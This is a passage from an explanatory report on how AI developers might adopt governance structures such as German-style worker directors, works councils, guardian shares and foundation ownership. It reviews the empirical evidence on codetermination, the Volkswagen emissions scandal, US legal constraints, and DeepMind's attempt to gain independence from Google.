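| More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose |
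| Coal, iron and steel, above 1,000 employees | Half of the seats apart from one neutral member | The neutral member |

Under a 1976 law, the board of a company with more than 2,000 employees has 12, 16 or 20 members. A candidate for chair needs two-thirds of the votes, but if nobody gets them, the shareholders' side picks the chair and the employees' side picks the deputy. The chair has a second vote in a tie. If a board of 20 splits ten to ten over closing a factory, the chair votes again and the shareholders win 11 to ten. But if one shareholder director sides with the employees, the employees win 11 to nine. Germany's constitutional court relied on the second vote in 1979, when it rejected employers' claim that the law took away shareholders' property rights.

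*What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review of the research by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), traces full parity in coal and steel to the powers that occupied Germany after 1945, which wanted to limit the influence of industrialists who had worked with the Nazis. In these industries, the employees' side must also approve the appointment of the manager responsible for labour matters.

Ordinary employees have one vote each, whatever their pay, and the directors they elect have the same rights as the other directors. Employees abroad generally cannot vote, which excluded more than half of Volkswagen's workforce. The supervisory board approves large investments, and German law requires each company to name other kinds of decisions that need the board's consent. An AI developer with a similar board could require the board's consent for model releases.

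### Works councils and workplace technology

A works council represents the employees of a single workplace and has no seats on the board, although the same people often serve on both. Workers can set one up at any workplace with at least five employees, but many never do. The review cites a study from the 1990s in which only about a fifth of eligible German workplaces had a council, though those workplaces employed about three-quarters of the workers.

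The council's strongest rights concern daily working conditions. An employer needs the council's agreement on working hours, leave arrangements and performance-related pay. It also needs agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if it does not intend to use the technology that way. This rule covers many AI tools, because much workplace software records what its users do. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

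In 2021, Germany gave works councils rights specific to AI. An employer must tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures. To assess an AI system, the council can hire an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one. Its right to approve guidelines for hiring, transferring and dismissing staff also applies if AI helps write them.

These rights have limits even inside the workplace. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a manufacturer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the employer was not monitoring staff because it could not see what they typed.

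The limits of works councils matter more at an AI developer, because the councils protect people only from technology at their own workplace. A developer's council could object to software that tracked its engineers' productivity, but it would have no say over whether the developer sold the same software to other employers or built a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The right to an expert at the company's expense is still worth copying, since elected representatives could use it to check management's safety claims.

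### Conflicting early studies

Early research on worker directors mostly compared companies with many of them to companies with few. *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that companies where employees held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to companies where they held a third. The companies with half also employed more people, and their managers' pay gave them less incentive to serve shareholders. An earlier version, *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2002), put the discount at 26%.

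Fauver and Fuerst (2006), in *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*, took a more favourable view of labour representation. They found that it was a powerful means of monitoring managers and reduced the losses caused by self-serving managers. Worker directors know how the business operates, so they can tell when managers are misleading the board.

The two results could both be right if a few worker directors help and too many do harm. *Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom* (Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues, 2011) found that among Germany's largest listed companies, market value relative to assets first rose and then fell as employees' power on the board increased. But the wider literature is too divided to settle the matter. Of 30 studies that the review cites from an earlier survey, 10 found a positive effect on performance, 11 found none and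 9 found a negative one.

Companies with more than 2,000 employees differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their boards, which makes such comparisons unreliable. *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth* also attributes the unreliability to small samples and to data collected so long after the 1976 law that much else had changed.

If the 31% discount is accurate, a company worth €1 billion with 1,990 employees would lose about €310 million in value by hiring 11 more people. Its owners would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold, so many companies should have just under 2,000 employees. Several studies have looked for such a cluster and found none, which Jäger and colleagues conclude is hard to reconcile with the discount. Some companies do avoid the rules in other ways, for example by becoming a European Company, a legal form that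 allows a single board without employees. But owners who stood to lose nearly a third of their wealth would probably put up more visible resistance.

### The 1994 reform

The ideal test would assign worker directors to companies at random, and a political compromise in 1994 came close to doing so. Until then, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give employees a third of the board seats. Private limited companies, a more common form, had to do this only if they had more than 500 employees. The government wanted to apply the 500-employee rule to both, while the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep the worker directors. In late May they agreed that existing stock corporations would keep their worker directors and that those founded from 10 August 1994 would follow the 500-employee rule.

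An engineering company with 100 employees founded that June must still have worker directors today, while one of the same size founded that October cannot have any, even though both face the same markets, taxes and interest rates. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) used wage records and company accounts to compare stock corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after it.

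Founders had little chance to choose which side of the cut-off to be on, because the compromise came as a surprise and parliament passed it within weeks. If those who disliked worker directors had waited until August, the comparison would mislead, because the later companies would have had more hostile owners as well as different boards. The number of new stock corporations did not jump after the cut-off. Both groups contained a similar mix of industries, and about half the companies in each survived for 20 years. An older company could not remove its worker directors by re-registering as a new stock corporation.

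Older companies may also pay more simply because they are older. The study therefore made the same before-and-after comparison for private limited companies, whose rules had not changed. If older stock corporations paid 3% more than younger ones, and older limited companies paid 2% more, only the remaining 1 percentage point could be an effect of worker directors. The reform clearly changed the boards. Among listed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29% of the seats in the older group and about 3% in the younger one.

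Worker directors had little or no effect on pay. After adjusting for differences between employees, Jäger and colleagues estimated that companies with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. Employees did not receive a larger share of what the company produced, and profits did not measurably change.

The more surprising result concerns investment. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that worker directors would frighten investors away, because employees could demand higher pay once the investors' money was spent. Suppose a machine costs *c* and would fetch *c*′ second-hand, and employees can bargain for a fraction φ of the surplus it creates. Investors will buy it only if it will produce at least

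*c* + (*c* − *c*′) × φ/(1 − φ).

If a machine costs 100 and can be resold for 40, it must produce about 107 to be worth buying when employees can claim a tenth of the surplus over its resale value, and 130 when they can claim a third. A machine that would produce 120 is worth buying only in the first case. Employee claims should discourage investment more at an AI developer, which cannot recover the money spent on a failed training run. With no resale value, an investment of 100 would have to produce 150 if employees could claim a third.

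In the German data, companies with worker directors had roughly 56% to 80% more fixed assets per employee. The margins of error are very wide, so the true figure could be much smaller, but the data do not fit the large fall that Jensen and Meckling predicted. One possible reason is that worker directors want the company to last and so favour investment over dividends. The study quotes Berthold Huber, a union leader then on the board of Siemens, as saying much the same in 2004.

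This is strong evidence about a narrow question. Employees held a third of the seats, so shareholders could always outvote them by voting together. Most of the companies had fewer than 500 employees, and few were listed on a stock exchange. A leading AI developer has thousands of employees and would fall under the rule that gives employees half the seats, which the 1994 reform did not change. The study also measured effects on companies and their staff, not on customers or neighbours.

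### Finland, Norway and larger shares of the board

Nordic studies support the German result. In 1990, Finland gave employees of companies with at least 150 workers the right to board representation. In a 2021 paper that the review describes, Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared those companies with similar ones that the law did not cover. Wages rose by about 1.6%, though the margin of error just includes zero. Fewer employees moved into unemployment, and productivity rose slightly. Blandhol and colleagues followed Norwegian companies that adopted worker directors and compared companies just above and below the legal size threshold. They too found little or no effect on wages.

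In both countries, as in the 1994 study, employees had a minority of the seats. The evidence on equal representation is thinner. Kim, Maug and Schneider compared German companies in which employees had half the seats with those in which they had a third. Employees with half the seats earned 3.3% less but had more protection against layoffs when business was bad. This looks like a kind of insurance, and suggests that employees use a stronger position to protect their jobs. German managers view one-third representation more favorably than equal representation. In surveys reported in the review, 57% of companies with one-third representation considered it an advantage and 19% a disadvantage. Among companies with equal representation, 34% considered it an advantage and 38% a disadvantage.

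Jäger and colleagues offer three explanations for the small effects. The laws may give employees too little power to change much. Managers in these countries may consult their staff whether or not the law requires it. Employees may already have gained, through unions and labour regulation, most of what worker directors could win for them. If the first explanation is right, an American law giving employees a minority of board seats would probably change little as well. If either of the others is right, the effects, good or bad, could be larger in the United States, where unions are weaker and managers consult less.

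### The emissions fraud at Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution from the American cars alone would cause 59 early deaths. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

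Employees had more power at Volkswagen than at almost any other large company. They elected ten of the 20 supervisory directors. The state of Lower Saxony, whose government needs the votes of Volkswagen's workers in elections, appointed two more. With 12 votes together, the employees and the state could outvote the Porsche and Piëch families, who owned most of the voting shares. The Volkswagen Law also requires two-thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 of the 20 directors, to approve building or relocating a factory, so the employees could block any relocation on their own.

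They also had a large say in choosing the leadership. In April 2015 Ferdinand Piëch, the chair of the supervisory board, tried to push out the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The employees' leaders and Lower Saxony supported Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned. Huber, a board member and former head of Germany's largest industrial union, took over as acting chair and was still leading the board when the fraud came out.

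No public evidence shows that the worker directors knew about the software. Volkswagen admitted in its guilty plea that engineers began designing it in 2006, when they realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American emissions limits at the planned cost, and that they and their supervisors hid it from regulators. Lawyers investigating for Volkswagen concluded in 2021 that Winterkorn had breached his duties by failing to find out promptly what had happened once questions reached him in July 2015. Volkswagen never published the full report of its first internal investigation, so outsiders cannot check how much the supervisory board might have learned.

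Soon after the scandal broke, the American governance scholars Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen blamed it on the make-up of the board. A controlling family, a state government and the employees each had separate interests, and almost nobody was there simply to supervise the managers. The employees wanted to keep jobs in Germany, which diesel sales supported. On this view, worker directors made oversight worse, because managers who protected employment could count on their support.

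Fiat Chrysler's conduct weakens the argument that worker directors caused Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Fiat Chrysler had no worker directors, but its American arm pleaded guilty in 2022 over deceptive emissions software in its diesel vehicles. Shareholder-elected directors evidently miss such frauds too. It is more reasonable to conclude that Volkswagen's worker directors, with half the seats, did not help prevent the fraud than that they caused it.

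The worker directors were supposed to know what happened on the shop floor, but that knowledge did not reach the boardroom. Bernd Osterloh, who led the works council and had sat on the supervisory board for about ten years, told staff after the scandal that Volkswagen needed a climate in which people could raise problems openly. An engineer at an AI developer who had hidden a bad test result might be just as unwilling to tell an elected colleague as to tell a manager.

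Managers can also win over the employees' representatives. In an earlier scandal, Volkswagen's personnel director, Peter Hartz, secretly arranged about €2 million in bonuses for Klaus Volkert, who headed the works council and sat on the supervisory board. The company also paid for luxury trips and prostitutes for members of the council. Courts convicted Hartz in 2007 and Volkert in 2008. A Norwegian labour committee had warned of a milder version of this danger in 1919, arguing that a worker director would become morally responsible for the company's management without having a real chance to influence it.

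### Do worker directors restrain harm to outsiders?

A single company cannot show whether companies with worker directors break environmental or safety laws less often. Few studies have tried to answer that question, and there seems to be no good one. Researchers have studied how worker influence relates to financial conduct. *Essays About Corporate Governance, Strategy, and Performance* (Fligge, 2024), for example, examines tax aggressiveness and earnings management.

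The closest evidence comes from a 2019 study in which Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols reported that listed German companies where employees had more influence were more likely to set specific targets for cutting emissions. This is mildly encouraging, but companies can set targets and then miss them. Good sustainability ratings can also mislead, since a leading sustainability index ranked Volkswagen first among the world's carmakers days before the fraud became public. The study also compares companies that differ in other respects, so it has the same weakness as the early work on share prices.

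Employees' views on pollution probably depend more on their interests than on their good intentions. They breathe the air inside a factory, so they have a direct reason to demand that it is clean. They have less reason to worry about exhaust fumes in Los Angeles, particularly if cleaner engines would mean less work for them. For this reason, German unions and carmakers have at times jointly opposed tighter European emissions limits. An AI catastrophe could harm a developer's staff along with everyone else, so they have a direct reason to want protection from it. Other AI risks, such as fraud or job losses among customers' employees, fall almost entirely on outsiders.

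### The case for worker directors at AI developers

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras believes that AI developers should give their employees much more power than German companies do. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that AI changes too quickly for outside regulators to keep up, and that strict rules may block useful work while weak ones let companies do as they like. She argues that the people who build the systems know the risks first and make choices about them every day. She points to a letter in which AI workers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. In her view, protecting workers after they speak out is not enough, because they still have no part in the decision.

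She proposes adding a second chamber alongside the existing board, as in a parliament with two houses. Investors would elect one chamber and employees the other. Major strategic decisions and the choice of top managers would need a majority in both. Unlike German shareholders, the investors would have no casting vote, so neither chamber could override the other. The employees' chamber could therefore block the release of an AI model.

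The law professors Dammann and Eidenmüller are more concerned with political power. In *Taming the corporate Leviathan* (2020), they write that a very large company can use its money and technology to weaken democratic institutions, and that AI increases that danger. They therefore compare co-determination with the separation of powers in a constitution. Americans divide power between a president and Congress without assuming that members of Congress are better people. Likewise, the argument for co-determination requires only that employees and shareholders can check each other, not that employees are more virtuous.

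The origin of parity in coal and steel gives this idea some historical support, since the occupying powers had much the same purpose. But the comparison with a constitution fits Ferreras's design better than the American bills that Dammann and Eidenmüller discuss. Those bills would give employees 40% or 45% of the seats, so worker directors would be a weak check on the investors' directors, just as Congress would be on a president who could outvote it. They could still object, ask for documents and ally themselves with a few investors' directors. Dammann and Eidenmüller also consider the objection that employees and shareholders may want the same thing, which is the most serious problem for both proposals at AI developers.

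### What employees of AI developers have wanted

In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. Ferreras mentions his dismissal and return but not the letter. The employees' chamber she proposes, elected by those same people, would almost certainly have refused to approve the dismissal.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing the development of AI. The letter is good evidence that concern about speed extends well beyond a few dissidents. But the OpenAI signatories were about 91% of their company's staff, whereas 1,100 people would be 5.5% of the staff if the companies concerned employed 20,000 between them. People who sign such a letter are also those who care most, while a director elected by employees has to win votes from everyone else.

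The episodes are easier to reconcile if employees distinguish between slowing the whole industry and slowing their own employer. A researcher may want every developer to move more carefully and still oppose a delay at her company alone, since a competitor would take its customers and perhaps release an equally dangerous model. Worker directors at one company could slow only that company. The letter is therefore better evidence that staff would support rules for everyone than that they would vote to hold back their own products.

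### Employees who own shares

Employee share ownership makes the conflict stronger. Germany's worker directors represent people who live mainly on their wages. Volkswagen paid its German factory workers a bonus of €5,900 for 2014, so they had some interest in profits but a much greater one in keeping their jobs. An AI researcher, by contrast, might earn $400,000 a year and own $4 million of her employer's shares. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 10%, she would lose $400,000, a full year's pay. Her interest in avoiding the delay would be nearly the same as an outside investor's, so an employees' chamber would be a weaker check than Ferreras expects.

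The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, recommends more power for staff but warns that they may not act in the public interest when a small elite can make a fortune. It suggests including support staff as well as senior engineers, which would help because support staff usually own fewer shares. But one of its models, the American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, would make the problem worse. Ginkgo gave employees' shares ten votes each when it listed in 2021. Under that system, votes go mainly to the employees who own the most shares, including founders, whereas production workers and engineers in Germany have one vote each.

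Anthropic has tried a different solution by tying its employees' Class E votes mostly to shares pledged to charity. Voters have given up personal profit on those shares, though they may still own many others. The charities would also lose money if a delay reduced the share price, and an employee who wanted to fund malaria research or AI safety might see that as a strong reason to oppose the delay.

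A developer could reduce the conflict by giving each employee one vote and barring the elected representatives from owning shares while they serve. It would have to pay the representatives well to compensate, and the employees who elect them would still own shares. A right to information would depend less on employees' willingness to lose money. Elected representatives could have access to safety tests, a budget for outside experts like a German works council's, and protection from dismissal. They would report to the mission guardian, which would decide what to do. A single worried representative could then raise an alarm even if most of her colleagues wanted to release the model.

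## What US law and investors allow an AI developer to copy

An American AI developer could write most of the foreign governance structures into its charter. Delaware law lets a company give one share a veto or the right to choose the board, and no law stops the company from reserving board seats for directors elected by staff. Enterprise foundations and works councils are harder to copy, because federal tax law penalises most foundations that control a business and federal labour law bars employers from setting up most kinds of staff council.

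### The tax on foundation control

Congress decided in 1969 that private foundations, which are charities that depend on one donor or a few, should not control companies. It did not restrict other charities. A Treasury report had warned four years earlier that donors were using foundations to run businesses for their own benefit. According to Eldar and Ørberg, the evidence was largely anecdotal, and the Treasury said it was making no judgment about whether other charities had similar problems.

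A private foundation and its insiders, such as its main donors and their families, may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting shares together. If a gift takes them above the limit, the foundation normally has five years to sell the excess. After that it owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess shares' value, and a further 200% if it still does not sell. If a founder gave a foundation her entire 60% stake in a company worth $10 billion, the excess would be 40% of the company, or $4 billion. The first tax would be $400 million a year and the second $8 billion, so in practice the foundation would have to sell.

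In 2018 Congress added an exception for businesses like Newman's Own, the food company owned by the actor Paul Newman's foundation. To qualify, the foundation must own all the company's voting shares and must not have bought them. The company must pay the foundation all its net operating income each year, apart from a reasonable reserve. The main donors and their families may not control both the company and the foundation.

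This exception is almost useless to an AI developer because it would leave outside investors with neither votes nor dividends. They could in theory hold non-voting shares, but the foundation would receive all the income. Novo Nordisk could not qualify, because outside investors hold voting shares and receive most of the dividends. A developer without investors would have to fund its data centres with donations, loans and whatever income the tax authorities let it keep as a reasonable reserve.

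A private foundation may also invest in a business mainly to advance its charitable purpose, if earning income is not a significant aim. The foundation must then monitor how the business spends the money and report this to the tax authorities. Eldar and Ørberg know of no business that a private foundation has come to control this way, and a developer that sells subscriptions to millions of people is unlikely to be the first.

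### Why OpenAI's parent falls outside the rule

OpenAI's non-profit parent qualified as a public charity, a category meant for organisations with broad support. It is therefore exempt from the 20% limit and from the rule that private foundations must spend about 5% of their assets on charity each year. At OpenAI's July 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $220 billion. As a private foundation, it would have had to give away about $11 billion a year, roughly nine times what the Novo Nordisk Foundation granted in 2024. Unless OpenAI started paying large dividends, the Foundation would have had to keep selling shares to fund those grants.

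This freedom may not last. Many public charities keep their status by passing a test of how much of their support comes from the public over five years, and dividends count against them. A charity that came to get most of its income from one company's dividends could fail the test, although there are other ways to qualify.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids the rule more simply, because it is not a charity and its share carries no claim on profits. Patagonia's split between a purpose trust and a non-profit avoids it too, because the non-profit is not a private foundation. An American founder can therefore copy Bosch's separation of votes from profits, even though the Danish design is mostly unavailable.

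### Special shares and the Moelis case

A Delaware charter can combine votes, dividends and vetoes in almost any way. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise, so the charter can also take decisions away from the directors. The golden share in U.S. Steel relies on this freedom.

Some small American companies have already used it to adopt steward-ownership. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2022) concludes that a version in which investors have no votes is lawful in Delaware, at least with some adjustments to terms that a court might not enforce.

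Raising money is the larger difficulty. The founder of Ziel, one such company, said many investors were reluctant to accept shares without votes. Thomas thinks they have good reason to worry, because the model does not oblige managers to put the mission first and gives investors no way to remove them. He proposes that each company write measurable targets into its governing documents and give investors more power if it misses them. This might work for a company that promises to hire a certain number of unemployed people. But if an AI developer missed a safety target, this would give more votes to investors, who lose the most from a delay. The extra votes should go to the guardian instead.

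A founder may prefer to put vetoes in a contract, because the board can sign one without asking shareholders. The investment bank Moelis & Company did this in 2014, when it promised to get its founder Ken Moelis's approval before most important decisions. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* reports that in February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held the promises void because they took away the board's power to manage the company.

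Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. The amendment, in effect since August 2024, lets a company agree with a current or future stockholder not to take certain actions, or to take them only with someone's approval. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot contain a term that would be unlawful in a charter. Dozens of law professors opposed the change, partly because it lets directors sign away their powers without a shareholder vote.

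On 20 January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court did not decide whether the promises were valid or address the substance of the 2024 amendment, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* reports that the court did say Moelis could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter.

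The charter is therefore the safest place for a guardian's veto, and it is also public. The one advantage of a contract is that shareholders cannot change it without the guardian's consent. But the 2024 amendment covers only contracts with shareholders, so a university or retired judge acting as guardian should hold at least one share.

A guardian with this much power also takes on duties, because Delaware's 2025 rules on conflicts of interest treat anyone entitled to choose a majority of the directors as a controlling stockholder. Controlling stockholders must not exploit the company or its other investors. Trustees with no financial interest are unlikely to do that, but they may still have to pay lawyers to show that they did not.

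### What the stock exchange requires

A developer should settle these arrangements before it lists. Nasdaq bars a listed company from unfairly reducing the voting rights of its existing public shareholders. Its examples include capping large shareholders' votes and issuing a new class of shares with extra votes. A limit like *The Economist*'s, or a founders' share like the one at Reuters, would probably have to be in the charter when the company lists. OpenAI can still do this if it lists in 2027, but Anthropic has already listed, so adding a second guardian with decisive votes would be much harder.

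Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to make up most of a company's board and to control executive pay and board nominations. It exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors, though they must still have an independent audit committee. The exemption suits a family that wants its own people on the board, but a foundation that controls an AI developer could use it to fill the board with allies. The developer can prevent this by giving up the exemption in its charter.

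Anthropic fits the definition awkwardly, because its founders control the general votes but its trust elects most of the directors. Nasdaq's rules allow such appointments, because they don't require independent directors to approve a nominee whom someone else has a legal right to choose.

Some large investors dislike unequal voting rights even where the exchange permits them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other asset owners, wants companies to end them within seven years of listing. An expiry date is reasonable when a founder holds the extra votes, since the founder may lose interest in the business or become bad at running it, but if a guardian held them, its protection would end on a known date regardless of how capable AI had become.

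### Councils and elected directors

The main legal obstacle to an American works council is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, passed when many employers ran "company unions" that they controlled to keep independent ones out. The Act forbids an employer to dominate or financially support a labour organisation. It defines that term very broadly, to include any committee in which employees take part and which deals with the employer over matters such as pay, hours or working conditions. A German-style council, whose costs the employer pays, would normally count as one.

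In 1992 the federal labour board applied the rule to Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer that had set up joint committees of workers and managers on subjects such as absence and pay. The board ordered the company to disband the committees. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the rule, but President Clinton vetoed it.

Volkswagen met the same problem when it considered a works council at its factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The company and the United Auto Workers believed a council would be lawful only if the workers first chose a union, which could then agree to share its role with the council. In February 2014 the workers rejected the union by 712 votes to 626, and the plan failed. Workers at the factory voted to join the union in 2024.

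A council that discussed only the dangers AI models pose to the public would probably be lawful, because a model's effect on outsiders is not a working condition. But the council could easily stray into working conditions, for example by asking for more staff to test a model or defending an engineer whom managers had punished for raising an alarm. One solution is to let the council make certain decisions itself, such as ordering another round of tests, because the labour board has held that a committee with real authority to decide is not "dealing with" the employer.

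Federal law does not stop a company from giving employees seats on its board. Chrysler gave one to the president of the United Auto Workers in 1980, when it needed the union's help to avoid bankruptcy. Under Delaware law, stockholders elect directors, but a charter can create a single share that elects two directors and give it to a trustee who must vote as the employees decide. Like the nominees of Tata's trusts, these two directors would owe their duties to the company.

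### What a charter cannot create

No charter can create a public supervisor like Denmark's. Eldar and Ørberg write that the Internal Revenue Service mostly checks whether charities obey tax law, and that state attorneys general have few resources and seldom act. An attorney general also has limited reason to police a large charity that works mostly in other states. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand commitments from OpenAI because its parent is a charity. A developer without a charitable parent could ask an attorney general to supervise its mission, but its charter could not give the attorney general the legal power to do so. It could instead hire a private auditor, but the auditor would depend on the company for fees.

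Delaware's Court of Chancery is expert and quick, and it can do part of what the Enterprise Chamber does in Amsterdam. It can order a company to show its records to a stockholder, settle a disputed election and appoint a custodian when a divided board cannot act. But it has no equivalent of the Dutch inquiry. A developer and its guardian could instead agree to let an arbitrator order investigations and suspend directors. The arbitrator's orders would bind only the agreement's signatories, and a manager who ignored them would stay in charge until a court enforced them.

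A charter also binds only one company, so only a law or an enforceable agreement can impose the same delay on its competitors. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, describes a proposal by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body within the US government that would oversee every company making frontier models. The proposal is based on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

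### Independence from investors

Eldar and Ørberg want Congress to replace the present division between private foundations and other charities. The law would ask whether a charity owns a business for income or for its mission, and whether outsiders have invested in it:

- A charity that owns a business for income could have co-investors. The business would have to pay it a reasonable share of the profits but could keep enough to grow.
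- A charity that owns a business for its mission would report on how the business serves that mission. A regulator could investigate and, in serious cases, remove a board that kept refusing to use its votes for the mission.
- Every charity would disclose who else had invested in its business, and nobody with a financial stake in the business could control the charity's decisions.

They know of no country that now requires this disclosure and independence. American law restricts a charity with one generous donor but leaves a charity with one powerful investor almost alone. They argue that this is backwards, because a donor has already given the money away and usually wants the charity to succeed, whereas an investor expects a return. OpenAI's history is a good example of the problem they describe.

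*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why rules aimed at shareholders may miss the main pressure on AI developers. OpenAI's board, for example, gave way in 2023 even though it was formally independent of Microsoft.

The chapter starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about why listed companies give up social aims. Suppose a woman owns 100 shares, and a bidder offers $10 a share above the market price for a plan that will cause pollution. She would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $5,000 to prevent the pollution, but if her decision has only a one in 100,000 chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth five cents to her. She sells, and so do thousands of shareholders like her. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, and suggest taking power away from shareholders to prevent it.

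OpenAI and Anthropic took power away from shareholders, but the chapter argues that they left it with "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in the profits. They can withhold scarce skills or computing power, and a rule about the charity's board would not change that.

Donors can also have interests of their own. Elon Musk helped fund OpenAI's non-profit and later founded a competing developer. Eldar and Ørberg would be suspicious of a donor who had invested in the charity's own business, but their rule should also cover a donor who owns a competitor of that business.

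They accept that American regulators may not be able to supervise charities as they propose. They point to the Charity Commission in England and Wales, which found, for instance, that the charity Fashion for Relief had spent heavily on luxury travel and little on its charitable purposes. This is good evidence that a regulator can detect wasted money, but not that it could judge AI safety. The ban on financial ties would be cheap and easy to check, and a developer could adopt it without waiting for Congress. The ban would deal with bribery and divided loyalty better than with dependence on other people's money.

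### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI company, sought an independent structure after Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google*, a profile of the company, reports that Hassabis, a co-founder, spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale and that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity. Google also promised an ethics board and agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

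DeepMind's founders wanted something firmer than promises. From about 2015 they reportedly discussed becoming a separate company under Alphabet, the parent company Google created that year. They later turned to a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that many charities use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy it. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes, and members of a non-profit version may not take the profits. Independent directors would have overseen DeepMind, and Google would have kept funding it.

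DeepMind's founders believed that a single company should not control powerful AI, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that negotiations for autonomy from Google had failed. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

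Google reportedly objected on financial grounds. It already owned DeepMind outright, and the founders were asking it to give up control but keep funding the business, just as AI was becoming central to Google's own products. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year.

DeepMind has since become less separate from Google. Google merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023, and in 2025 dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Alex Turner, who resigned from the company, had tried to stop it from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. If his account is right, little remains of the condition on military use.

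Hassabis had the most bargaining power in 2013, when he could still refuse to sell. He did bargain then, but nobody outside Google received a share, a veto or a right to sue if Google changed its mind. Reuters' trustees were in a much better position when Thomson made its offer, because they already held a share that could block the deal.

DeepMind might have lost the sale if it had demanded stricter terms. Its early investors had put in about £2 million, and it could hardly have covered losses of hundreds of millions a year without a rich owner. Founders who expect to need that much money should therefore create the guardian's share while investors are still competing to invest, and give it to someone the eventual buyer cannot dismiss.
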